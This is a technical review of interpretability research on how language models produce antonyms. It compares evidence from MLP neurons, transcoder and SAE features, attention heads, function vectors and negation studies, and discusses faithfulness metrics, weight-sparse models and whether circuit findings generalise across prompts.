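A neuron can affect the model's answer to "The opposite of hot is" even if it has nothing to do with opposites in general. It might promote the word "cold", represent temperature, or respond to any question about a word. Calling it an antonym neuron requires stronger evidence. Removing it should make the model worse at opposites for word pairs that weren't used to find it. Setting it to a value within its normal range should make the model give opposites on prompts that ask for something else. Neither change should have much effect on how the model handles synonyms, other words from the same category, or ordinary text.

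Suppose that a search using only "hot" and "cold" turns up four neurons. The table gives the result one would expect from each.

| What the neuron does | Remove it on "The opposite of fast is" | Drive it on "Another word for fast is" | Remove it on "Another word for hot is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals that the answer should be an opposite | "Slow" becomes less likely | "Slow" becomes more likely | Little change |
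| Promotes "cold" | Little change | "Cold" becomes more likely | Little change |
| Carries the idea of temperature | Little change | Temperature words become more likely | "Warm" becomes less likely |
| Responds to any question about a word | "Slow" becomes less likely | No particular shift towards "slow" | "Warm" becomes less likely |

Only the neuron that signals an opposite passes all three tests. A group of neurons could also pass them together even if none of them passes alone.

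A brief search of preprints found no study that locates MLP neurons for antonyms and then removes them or sets their activations, and there may be no published one. The relation-specific neurons that Liu and colleagues zeroed were for facts about people, places and companies. The available evidence comes from a study that traced antonym prompts through MLP neurons without intervening on them, and from interventions on other units or on related tasks.

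### Tracing antonyms in nine languages

Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the opposite of big?" Their 54 prompts covered six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in nine languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Hindi and Arabic). For each prompt, they calculated each neuron's attribution score for the answer and kept the neurons that scored above a threshold. They used AUROC to check whether a neuron's scores separated, for example, the nine prompts about "hot" from the other 45. They compared attribution scores rather than activations, so the test does not pick out a neuron that responds to "hot" but contributes nothing to the answer.

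Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language of the prompt, and tens encoded the word or the semantic axis (size, speed or temperature). One neuron in layer 16 had a higher score on the "hot" prompts in all nine languages than on any other prompt. Another, in layer 14, scored higher on the prompts for both temperature words than on any others. But Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that encoded the antonym relation on every prompt, although in their state-capital task one important neuron was active on every prompt.

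The difference is not surprising. The right answer for every state is a capital, but each of the six antonym words is the right answer to one question and the word to avoid in another. A neuron could therefore help with all six only by signaling that the question asks for an opposite.

#### Words, answers and near misses

Automatic descriptions suggest that the neurons Arora and colleagues classify by word include some that recognise the word in the question and others that promote the answer. Every prompt about "cold" has the answer "hot", so a neuron that recognises "cold" and a neuron that promotes "hot" can separate the prompts equally well. A layer-2 neuron for "cold" responds to words such as the German "kalter", so it probably recognises the word in the question. A layer-26 neuron also scores highly on the "cold" prompts, but its description is about high temperatures. It contributes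 far more when the question is about "cold" (3.8%) than when it is about "hot" (about 0.6%), so it probably promotes the answer. A layer-27 neuron probably promotes the answer too, because it contributes 5% on prompts about "big" and nothing on the others, and its description mentions phrases for small things.

These examples suggest that early neurons detect the word, middle ones represent the axis and late ones promote the answer. The axis neurons resemble those that Huang and colleagues found responding to both "below" and "above". These findings don't explain how the model gets from "cold" to "hot", the step an antonym neuron would have to help with.

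A few neurons have descriptions that sound closer to the antonym relation itself. One in layer 19 supposedly responds to "duality or contrast". Its average contribution is zero for size, −0.66% for speed and, calculated from the other averages, about −0.4% for temperature, so if anything it works slightly against the right answer. Another in layer 19, described as responding to conjunctions that indicate contrast, contributes an average of 0.65% for "big" and almost nothing for the other words. A layer-12 neuron, whose description concerns questions about word associations, averages −4.6% in English and −1.8% in the other languages. It may detect the type of question, but it also works against the right answer.

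The design could also have missed antonym neurons that work in only some languages. All 54 prompts ask for an opposite, so a neuron that responds to requests for an opposite in English would look like a neuron for English. Some of the language neurons may also be responding to the template. For example, the description of one English neuron is about the word "Answer", which began every English reply. Adding "What is another word for big?" in each language would separate these possibilities. It would also allow a direct AUROC for the antonym relation, which requires some prompts that don't ask for an opposite.

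Arora and colleagues say in introducing these case studies that they will examine steering effects, but they report no steering or ablation for antonyms. The word and axis neurons have high attribution scores, but the reported results don't show whether changing these neurons would change the answer.

### Learned features for "opposite"

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found units for the antonym relation in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. These units were features of a cross-layer transcoder, not neurons. The transcoder is a separate network, trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers using a larger set of features that are rarely active. A feature can correspond to a pattern across many neurons and contribute to the outputs of several layers.

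The researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and for antonyms activated features for largeness, while other features determined the language of the answer. The antonym features were active in the middle layers at the last token, just before the model gave an opposite.

To test these features, the researchers suppressed them and inserted the features that were active when an English prompt asked for a synonym of "small". The model then gave a synonym in the language of the original prompt, although the inserted features came from an English prompt. In a second experiment, the researchers left the antonym features alone and replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. They could therefore change the operation without changing the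 word, and the same operation worked on another word.

This is much closer to the evidence needed for antonym neurons. However, the synonym experiment suppressed one set of features and inserted another, so it does not show what removing the antonym features alone would do. The researchers also set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, and the answer changed at about four times. Other parts of the model may therefore also have represented the request for an opposite, and the synonym features had to be strong enough to outweigh them.

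The directions that the synonym and antonym features read from the residual stream all have positive dot products with one another, so the synonym features aren't antonym features with the sign reversed. The two sets respond to partly similar inputs, which makes sense because both kinds of prompt mention a word and ask for a related one.

The antonym features seem to influence the features for largeness largely through attention. They affect which positions the attention heads read from, and the heads then bring the relevant information to the last token. The tracing method could not represent these changes in attention, so the researchers inferred this part of the mechanism rather than tracing it in detail.

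### Attention heads that map words to opposites

An attention head reads from selected earlier positions and multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix. That matrix can map "hot" to "cold" without any neuron for opposites. One researcher looked for such matrices in 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters, using 54 pairs of antonyms. For each head, the researcher calculated which of the 108 words the matrix would promote most if the head read a given word. The head's score was the share of words for which the most promoted word was the listed opposite.

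The best head in Pythia-1B scored just over 60%, while guessing would score less than 1%. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as giving "soft" as the opposite of "loud" when the list had "quiet". Visual inspection showed an antonym head in 11 of the 13 models. In the other two, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the best heads promoted words from the same category, whether they were synonyms or antonyms. An antonym head in Pythia-2.8B also suppressed its input word, which would help the model avoid answering "hot" when asked for the opposite of "hot".

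The weights suggest how one matrix could work for many pairs. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches, shrinks or reverses without turning it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix does so. In nearly all the antonym heads, the largest eigenvalues had negative real parts and almost no imaginary part, so the matrix reverses the corresponding directions. In Pythia-1B, these eigenvalues were close to −1. Suppose that the vectors for "hot" and "cold" share a part t, for temperature, and differ by the sign of a part d:

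hot = t + d and cold = t − d

If the matrix M keeps t and reverses d, then

M(hot) = t − d = cold and M(cold) = t + d = hot

The same matrix can also reverse the directions for size and speed. A single neuron could reverse at most one direction, so reversing several independent directions would take several neurons.

This account remains a hypothesis. The researcher tried to isolate and manipulate the reversed directions, but the results were inconclusive. A head may also have to convert words from the model's input representation to its output representation, so its eigenvalues may reflect more than one function.

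The researcher also tested the heads by ablation, replacing each head's output with its mean, one head at a time, in the four models with the highest-scoring antonym heads. The prompt listed antonym pairs, one per line, and the researcher measured how badly the model predicted the second word of each pair. Ablating the highest-scoring head generally had a large effect, and in two of the four models it had the largest effect of any head. These results support the analysis of the weights, but they do not show that the heads are specific to antonyms. The prompt used the same words as the search, there was no matching test on synonyms, and a head could matter because it detects the pattern of the list.

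These heads may still depend on MLP neurons. The matrices gave useful results only when the words had first passed through the attention and MLP layers of the first block. Removing neurons from that MLP layer could therefore make the model worse at producing antonyms by making "hot" harder to recognise, and it would probably make the model worse at producing synonyms too.

#### Function vectors

In 2024, Todd and colleagues gave models prompts that demonstrate a task with several examples, such as words followed by their antonyms. They averaged the outputs of selected attention heads over many such prompts and summed the averages into one vector, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task on a new prompt without examples. For antonyms, it can make the model follow a word with its opposite.

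A function vector for antonyms therefore behaves as one would expect of a neuron that signals an opposite, and later layers have to combine it with the word in the prompt. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Language Models Process Negation* that this research doesn't examine in depth how the model then carries out the function. The model may do some of this in its MLP layers. They also cite Elhelo and Geva (2025), who found attention heads that encode the mapping between antonyms, a finding that agrees with the analysis of the 13 models.

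#### Related choices between opposites

Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, found a larger role for MLP layers. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", where the expected answer is "bad". Two attention heads in layer 10 promoted repeating "good", while a circuit of MLP layers and attention heads combined the word "good" with the label "Negative". The MLP layers were mainly responsible for encoding the label.

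That label makes the task easier than finding an antonym. A model could answer "bad" because "Negative" calls for a negative word, without working out the opposite of "good". A neuron that promotes negative words would help on this prompt and hurt when the labels are reversed. Nguyen and colleagues took the useful precaution of testing both directions, but in both the label still indicates what kind of word should follow. They also intervened on attention heads, not MLP neurons, and made the model reverse the sentiment more often by changing how strongly certain heads pass on the original word or the new label.

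In *For What Reason?* (2026), Bhattacharyya and Wein studied sentences in which a model must choose between "able" and "unable". For example, "John studied hard, so he was" calls for "able", but the same sentence with "yet" instead of "so" calls for "unable". They patched activations between such sentences in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Patching MLP activations in one layer changed little, but patching attention outputs could reverse the choice. This fits the view that attention contributes more than the MLPs, although the model was following the logic of a sentence and had not been asked for an antonym. Patching one layer at a time could also miss an effect that several MLP layers produce together.

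### Why "not hot" is different from "the opposite of hot"

There are now detailed studies of how models process negation, but negation is not a good substitute for antonyms. "Not hot" only excludes an answer, so "cold", "cool" and "lukewarm" all fit, whereas "the opposite of hot" requires the other end of the scale. Negation also works where there is no opposite. Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", but no city is the opposite of Madrid. The two tasks have the same answer only when there are just two possibilities, such as "true" and "false".

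A model can use a shortcut for negation that fails for antonyms. It could answer "Paris" whenever it is asked what is not the capital of a country, and it would be wrong only about France. Always answering "cold" when asked for an antonym would be wrong for nearly every word. Evidence that neurons help with negation therefore doesn't show that they can produce antonyms.

Zhou and colleagues studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested whether the models promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians, or construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes alternatives such as "mammal". They found both mechanisms, but construction contributed more. Attention first moves information about "not" to the position of the excluded word. Attention in the middle layers then carries the combined representation to the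 last token, where MLP layers amplify it. In more than 80% of their examples, the outputs of these middle attention layers promoted concepts related to the negated phrase.

The models nevertheless often gave the wrong answer. On the negated prompts, Llama preferred the right answer to the wrong one only 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet adding "not" shifted its preference in the right direction in 97.4% of cases. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention heads in later layers that promote words associated with the excluded concept. When they stopped the attention heads from reading other words from a certain layer onwards, accuracy rose to as much as 67.8%. They report results for the best layer in each model, so the improvement may be smaller for a layer chosen in advance.

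#### The 256 negation neurons

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough interventions on MLP neurons. The study paired questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions. Across eight models, 37% to 71% of correct answers to the original questions stayed the same when the question was negated.

The main analysis of the mechanism used Gemma 3-12B-IT and cases where the model changed its answer, for example from "Madrid" to "Paris". Attribution patching gave scores to 353,280 neurons at the last token of the prompt, in the layers after the one where a general signal for negation had been found. The top 1% of these neurons accounted for 39.7% of the total positive score. The top 256 were fixed as a list and tested on 1,540 pairs of prompts that had not been used to select them.

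They ran the negated prompt with the 256 neurons set to their activations on the ordinary prompt. On average, this reversed 24.7% of the shift that negation caused in the model's preference between the original and alternative answers, compared with 0.1% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. They measured preference with the log-probabilities of whole answers, whereas Miller and Neo used the same kind of measure for "a" and "an" with logits. The model also returned to its original answer in 43.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% without an intervention. These results are strong evidence that the neurons contribute to negation on unseen questions, but they don't show that the neurons do nothing else, because the only comparison was with random neurons.

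The 256 neurons are also less general than a single list suggests. Yoon and colleagues made separate lists for 72 groups of questions, each about one type of relation. On average, only 21.5% of the neurons on these lists were also on the overall list. Restoring five selected attention heads produced a shift of 21.4%, almost as large as the shift from restoring the neurons. Restoring both produced a shift of 35.2%, less than the two separate shifts added together, so the heads and neurons partly have the same effect or depend on each other.

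#### Doubling the neurons' response

Yoon and colleagues also tried to correct the model when it repeated its original answer on a negated prompt. They doubled the change that negation had caused in a neuron's activation. For example, they set a neuron to 2.0 if its activation was 1.0 on the ordinary prompt and 1.5 on the negated one. On 606 prompts where Gemma had repeated a correct original answer, the share of repeated answers fell from 100% to 58.6%. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for the antonym relation that appeared on every prompt, the share fell to 63.7% in the same experiment. These percentages don't measure whether the new answers were sensible.

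Yoon and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote favoured candidates within a category rather than identifying which answer to exclude. The neurons tended to favour similar candidates even when the original answers differed. The models were also more likely to repeat an answer if it was the one they usually gave to negated questions of that type. A model that favours "Paris" can therefore be right when asked what is not the capital of Spain but wrong when asked the same about France.

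The neurons also suppress answers. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the neurons' response in cases where Gemma had already succeeded, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 on average. The log-probability of the alternative fell by 1.06, a loss of about two thirds of its probability, so the alternative gained on the original mainly because the original fell further. The two findings are compatible if the neurons lower some answers and raise others in roughly the same way for a whole category, because such neurons can suppress "Madrid" strongly without identifying it as the answer to exclude.

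Yoon and colleagues also found a general signal for negation, comparable to the signal for opposites that an antonym neuron might provide. In Gemma's middle layers, negation shifted the residual stream at the last token in a similar direction for many questions. Subtracting this direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The signal is a direction, like a function vector, rather than a single neuron.

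### Why some studies find antonym units and others do not

Claude 3.5 Haiku may have a more unified mechanism for antonyms than Llama 3.1 8B. The studies can't rule this out because they never searched the same model for both neurons and learned features. The antonym heads are some evidence against a large difference between models, since they appeared in most of the 13 models and in more than one family. Tracing the 54 prompts through both neurons and transcoder features in Llama would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the type of unit studied.

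The results are also more compatible than they first appear. Arora and colleagues looked for one neuron that encodes the relation on all prompts in nine languages. Anthropic's researchers found a group of features and tested them together in three languages. Of the 27 features they assigned to the shared parts of the mechanism, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in the simplified circuit for each language. Llama might have a group of antonym neurons that meets the same standard.

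A group of neurons could be hard to see if each one contributes only a little. Arora and colleagues used a threshold of 0.005, apparently equal to a score of 0.5%. In an extreme case, 300 neurons that each contributed 0.3% would account for 90% of the total, but none would appear in the circuit. Results for negation in Gemma give some reason to take this possibility seriously, since the effect is spread over so many neurons that even the top 3,533 accounted for less than half of the positive attribution score. A transcoder could represent a pattern across hundreds of neurons as a few features, which would explain why the antonym relation is easier to find in transcoder features.

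Attention is another explanation, with more direct evidence. Attention heads can map many words to their opposites with one matrix, and ablating some of these heads makes antonyms harder to predict. In Claude, the antonym features seem to act by changing what the heads read. RelP, the method Arora and colleagues used, leaves out such effects, so a Llama neuron that acted the same way could score near zero.

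In the most plausible account, many neurons, and perhaps some heads, contribute to a signal in the residual stream that the answer should be an opposite. Attention heads use this signal and the word in the question to bring forward information about the opposite, and late neurons promote the answer. This account fits the word and axis neurons in Llama, the features in Claude, the antonym heads and the function vectors. But these results come from different models, and no experiment has tested the whole sequence in any one of them.

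To test this directly in Llama, an experimenter could score neurons with a method that lets attention weights change, then ablate the highest-scoring ones together on new word pairs, with and without holding the heads' attention weights at their original values. Holding the weights fixed should remove much of the neurons' effect if attention maps one word to another, but leave a substantial effect if the neurons themselves help choose the word.

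## Benchmarks that compare neurons with other units

Anthropic found its antonym features using a separately trained network, whereas Arora and colleagues traced antonyms through a model's own neurons. Many researchers prefer learned features because they doubt that a single neuron is a meaningful unit. If they are right, removing one neuron while the model completes "The opposite of hot is" may disturb several unrelated functions and barely change an antonym signal spread across many neurons. Benchmarks test this by counting how many units of each kind are needed to account for the same behaviour.

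### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as requests for an opposite and closing brackets in computer code. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains how such neurons can arise. A model may have far more features of text to represent than it has neurons. It can represent them all by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with the others, which is called superposition.

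Suppose a model has two coordinates for three features: temperature, size and speed. It can represent them as directions 120 degrees apart, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate is then nonzero for all three features, so it is polysemantic. If only temperature is present, with strength 1, the dot product with the size direction is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. If temperature and size are both present with strength 1, the dot product with each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

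The small models in *Toy Models of Superposition* had both polysemantic neurons and neurons with one clear meaning. According to the paper, neurons in the first MLP layer of real language models are often extremely polysemantic.

### What learned features add, and what they get wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the overlapping directions. It rewrites a vector x from inside the model, such as the output of an MLP layer, as

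x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a feature's learned direction, each f is that feature's activation, b is a constant vector and ε is the error. Training favours a small error and few active features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 64 features for every coordinate of Pythia-70M's vectors, and the error still accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

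A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two on a model built so that the true components of each MLP output were known. The average cosine similarity to the true components was about 53% higher for the transcoder's directions than for the SAE's.

Both methods can mislead in ways that the size of the error does not reveal. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training the same SAE twice on the same data may produce different concepts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a small artificial model that cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used to study antonyms, can also replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same output.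 A transcoder might therefore show "small" leading directly to "large" even though the model goes through an intermediate step. Neurons avoid these errors because they are part of the model, but they can still be hard to interpret.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To compare units, researchers select a circuit C and measure the average logit difference m in four conditions. M is the intact model. In C, the experimenter keeps the circuit and ablates all other units of the same kind. In C̄, the experimenter ablates the circuit and keeps the rest, and in ∅ the experimenter ablates all of them. Then

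Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves the model's full average preference for the right answer, and 0 means keeping the circuit is no better than ablating everything. The best completeness score is 0, because removing a complete circuit should do as much damage as removing every unit. A completeness of 1 means the model does just as well without the circuit.

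In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.0 in the intact model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 2.75 with only the circuit kept and 1.0 with only the circuit removed. Faithfulness is (2.75 − 0.5)/(3.0 − 0.5), or 0.9, and completeness is (1.0 − 0.5)/(3.0 − 0.5), or 0.2. A circuit can score well on faithfulness but poorly on completeness, where lower is better. For example, both scores may be 1 if a second group of neurons can do the same job as the circuit.

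Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out neurons that work against the right answer. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that researchers use the word for two goals: finding the components that help a model perform a task, and finding all those that affect its answer, including harmful ones. They therefore compute two scores over a range of circuit sizes. One is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is larger when circuits leave out harmful components. The other is the area between that curve and 1, which is larger when circuits depart from the model's behaviour in either direction.

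### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Marks and colleagues introduced the subject-verb agreement benchmark that Arora and colleagues later used. Its four tasks differ in what comes between the subject and the verb. A typical prompt is "The secretaries near the cars", where the correct next word is "have". Its paired prompt begins "The secretary", and the correct next word is "has". In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 SAE features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

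The "neurons" in that comparison, which seemed to favour SAEs strongly, were coordinates of the residual stream and of the outputs of attention and MLP layers. Arora and colleagues repeated the test on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and included neurons measured before the down-projection, W₂. For each task, they used 300 pairs of prompts to score the units and 40 other pairs to test the circuits. They kept the highest-scoring units and set all other units of the same kind to their mean activations.

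With integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Scoring the neurons with RelP eliminated the difference from SAE features, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neuron activations also did much better than MLP outputs and about as well as SAE features. The advantage remained in Llama when Arora and colleagues scored neurons without a contrasting prompt, and when they used zero ablation instead of mean ablation.

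Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so the 200 units probably include fewer than 200 different neurons. Each comparison also appears to ablate only one kind of unit, which would leave the attention layers working normally. If so, 200 activations can substitute for the rest of the MLP activations on this task, but the model still needs attention to produce the right verb. This matters for antonyms because attention heads may do much of the computation that turns "hot" into "cold".

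#### Why the down-projection changes the count

Suppose one neuron is enough to make the model prefer "have". Before W₂, an experimenter can preserve its effect by keeping one number, its activation. W₂ multiplies that activation by an output vector with 4,096 entries, most of them nonzero. An experimenter who keeps or ablates individual output coordinates must therefore keep many of them to preserve the same effect, and each also includes contributions from thousands of other neurons.

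Arora and colleagues explain this by saying that the hidden coordinates are a "privileged basis", because f acts on each one separately. Rotating the hidden vector would change what f does to it and therefore change the model. The output coordinates are not privileged, because if one rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, Llama would compute the same answers with completely different output coordinates.

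The attribution scores fit this explanation. Scores for neuron activations varied more and had more extreme values than those for other units, so the top few made up more of the total. The top neuron scores were also spread more evenly across layers, while the top scores for MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two.

Mueller and colleagues tested SAEs on the different problem of locating where a model represents a particular piece of information that it uses in a task. SAE features were no better than ordinary coordinates of the hidden vectors. This weakens the case for SAEs but doesn't directly support neurons, because those coordinates aren't MLP neurons. The best method learned its directions from labelled examples, which SAEs don't use.

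#### Limits of the benchmark

Subject-verb agreement is an easy case because the prompts follow templates and every answer depends on whether one noun is singular or plural. A few neurons that favour plural verbs can help on every plural prompt, but antonym prompts have no such answer in common. The small circuits therefore don't imply that antonyms would need only 200 neurons.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even a small circuit, if reasonably comprehensive, has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also selected the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They have since developed an automated system that groups and describes the neurons, which they consider a substantial answer to this problem.

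Automatic descriptions of neurons are unreliable on this task too. On the prompts about secretaries and cars, the highest-scoring neuron at the subject noun was in layer 19. One description linked its positive activations to the token "podem", a Portuguese plural verb meaning "can", and another linked its negative activations to "direct references to objects or concepts". Both descriptions missed the property that mattered for the task. When Arora and colleagues read the examples themselves, they found that negative activations occurred on plural English subjects such as "they".

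### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neurons and learned features can overlap substantially. They searched 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" made up 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were much less common in early layers.

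They also compared transcoders with the model's own neurons, keeping only the strongest activations at each token and treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | Neurons did better, after training a linear correction to their combined output |
| Reconstructing the MLP layer's output | Transcoders did better |
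| Consistency of meaning among the strongest activations | About equal |
| Consistency of meaning across a wider range of activations | Transcoders did better |
| Finding a unit that is most active on a particular two-word phrase | Transcoders succeeded for 76% of phrases, neurons for almost none |

The third and fourth rows suggest that a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is highly active and several when it is moderately active. An experimenter who studies only the examples that activate it most strongly may therefore not expect some of the changes that result from setting it to zero.

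Transcoders also found few features reliably. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with a million features twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. Some of the remaining features may still be useful. On a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons, while transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a unit specific to red. Such combinations may explain why researchers have found learned features for antonyms but no single antonym neuron.

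### Splitting one neuron into channels

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, keep the neuron as the unit but divide its weights into several readable parts, which they call vocabulary channels. Their method, ROTATE, needs no text. It starts with one of the neuron's weight vectors, w, and calculates its dot product with the vector for every token. In a mixed neuron, few tokens stand out. ROTATE searches for a rotated vector v on which a few tokens stand out sharply, by minimising

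−λ log(1 + K(v)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

Here K is kurtosis, which is high when a few scores are far more extreme than the rest. λ sets the weight of kurtosis, and the cosine term keeps v close to the original vector. ROTATE then excludes the tokens that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested random neurons from two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. They had a language model write texts matching a channel's description and checked whether the neuron was more active on them than on other texts. Depending on the layer, this was true of 46–71% of channels, compared with 33–49% of the SAE features matched to the same neurons. Combining a neuron's channel descriptions also produced better overall descriptions than those Arora and colleagues had used. On moderately strong activations, a language model judge preferred the new descriptions in 63–69%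 of comparisons.

To remove one channel, they subtract it from the weights:

w − (w · v)v

with v scaled to length 1. Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights reduced its activation to nearly zero on texts assigned to that channel and left it almost unchanged on others. Part of this contrast follows from the design, because they assigned each text to the channel with which it had the largest dot product, and the subtraction has more effect when that product is large. The tests of output weights avoid this problem. When the model put the altered vector into words, tokens from the removed channel became 87–90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

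These tests are more convincing than the channels' lists of tokens. In a sample from Gemma, the median token on those lists ranked 122,302nd of 256,000 by its dot product with the original weights, about where a random token would be. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that channels reveal information that isn't visible in the original scores. It also means a readable list is not enough to show that the neuron promotes those words. The method also can't find functions unrelated to particular tokens, such as tracking a word's position.

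#### A neuron for polarity and "until"

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B shows why channels could matter for antonyms. It activates positively on technical text about negation or plus and minus signs, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found a gate channel for "negative" and another for "until". The output channels suggest that a positive activation promotes words such as "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and closing brackets. A negative activation promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

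This neuron promotes "negative" and "positive" together, so it can't by itself choose the opposite of either, and the available evidence doesn't support calling it an antonym neuron. Because it is polysemantic, an intervention on it can confuse the effects of its two functions. Setting its activation to zero removes both functions, and pushing it below zero introduces words about delay as well as reducing the emphasis on polarity. A more precise experiment would remove only the polarity channel and then test the prompt "The opposite of negative is".

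### Models trained to have simple circuits

One can also train a model so that its neurons are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

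One circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. If a model represented hot and cold with opposite signs of one activation, a circuit for antonyms could be similarly simple, though it would also have to reverse the sign.

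These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and some of their neurons are still polysemantic, especially in more complex tasks. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change through these maps, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This is preliminary evidence that a sparse model can help explain an ordinary one.

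A small, readable circuit may still be a wrong account of how the model works. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then gave the circuit-finding method a nonsense task in which the required answer was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The method found a circuit of about 30 units that was right over 95% of the time, although the model had never learned such a rule. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 units. The method selected units by training for the required answers, so it could find combinations that worked only because everything else was ablated.

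A commenter on Drori's post suspects a similar problem in recent work on neurons but has not checked. The risk is probably lower for Arora and colleagues, who rank neurons by attribution score and do not search for the set that gives the best answers. Still, they ablate hundreds of thousands of neurons at once, and some of the resulting errors may cancel out. The commenter suggests ablating varying subsets of the units outside the circuit. If about 200 neurons account for the model's choice of verb, ablating any subset of the other neurons should not change that choice.

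## Whether the findings carry over to other inputs and models

Arora and colleagues tested their subject-verb agreement neurons on new prompts, but these followed the same templates as the prompts used to find the neurons, and each set of neurons came from a single model. A result like this could hold more widely in several ways, each of which needs its own test. The neurons might also matter on prompts with different wording. They might have little effect on related tasks, so that removing neurons for antonyms would not impair the model's performance on synonyms. Neurons with the same role might also exist in a copy of the model trained from a different random start, in a larger model, or in a model from another developer.

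### Other prompts for the same task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much the important neurons vary from prompt to prompt. They studied five models on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the task with Mary and John, a multiple-choice task that requires copying a colour from the prompt, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they calculated attribution scores for all neurons and kept the top 10%. They included a neuron in the task's circuit if it was in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

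The task's circuit typically included only 3.9% of the neurons in any one prompt's top 10% with integrated gradients, and 4.5% with RelP. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to be in the top 10% on 85% of prompts, almost none qualified. Whole MLP layers and attention heads were much more consistent. Their corresponding figures at the original threshold were 88.6% and 78.4%.

The top 10% in these models is about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, so the 3.9% that recur number about 900 to 1,400. Chance alone wouldn't produce this many, because a neuron that entered the top 10% at random would almost never do so on half of 1,000 prompts. When Li and Subramani set the recurring neurons to zero on 200 new prompts per task, accuracy on most tasks fell much more than when they zeroed an equal number of random neurons.

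The 3.9% figure gives equal weight to every neuron in the top 10%, although many probably contribute very little. Even the smallest set Li and Subramani tried, the top 1%, contains over 2,000 neurons, compared with roughly 200 units in Arora and colleagues' circuits. The few dozen most influential neurons may therefore be more consistent than the rest. An antonym study could check this by reporting how often each top-ranked neuron stays near the top of the list across word pairs. The negation neurons in Gemma give some reason to expect variation, since the lists for different groups of questions overlapped only partly with the overall list.

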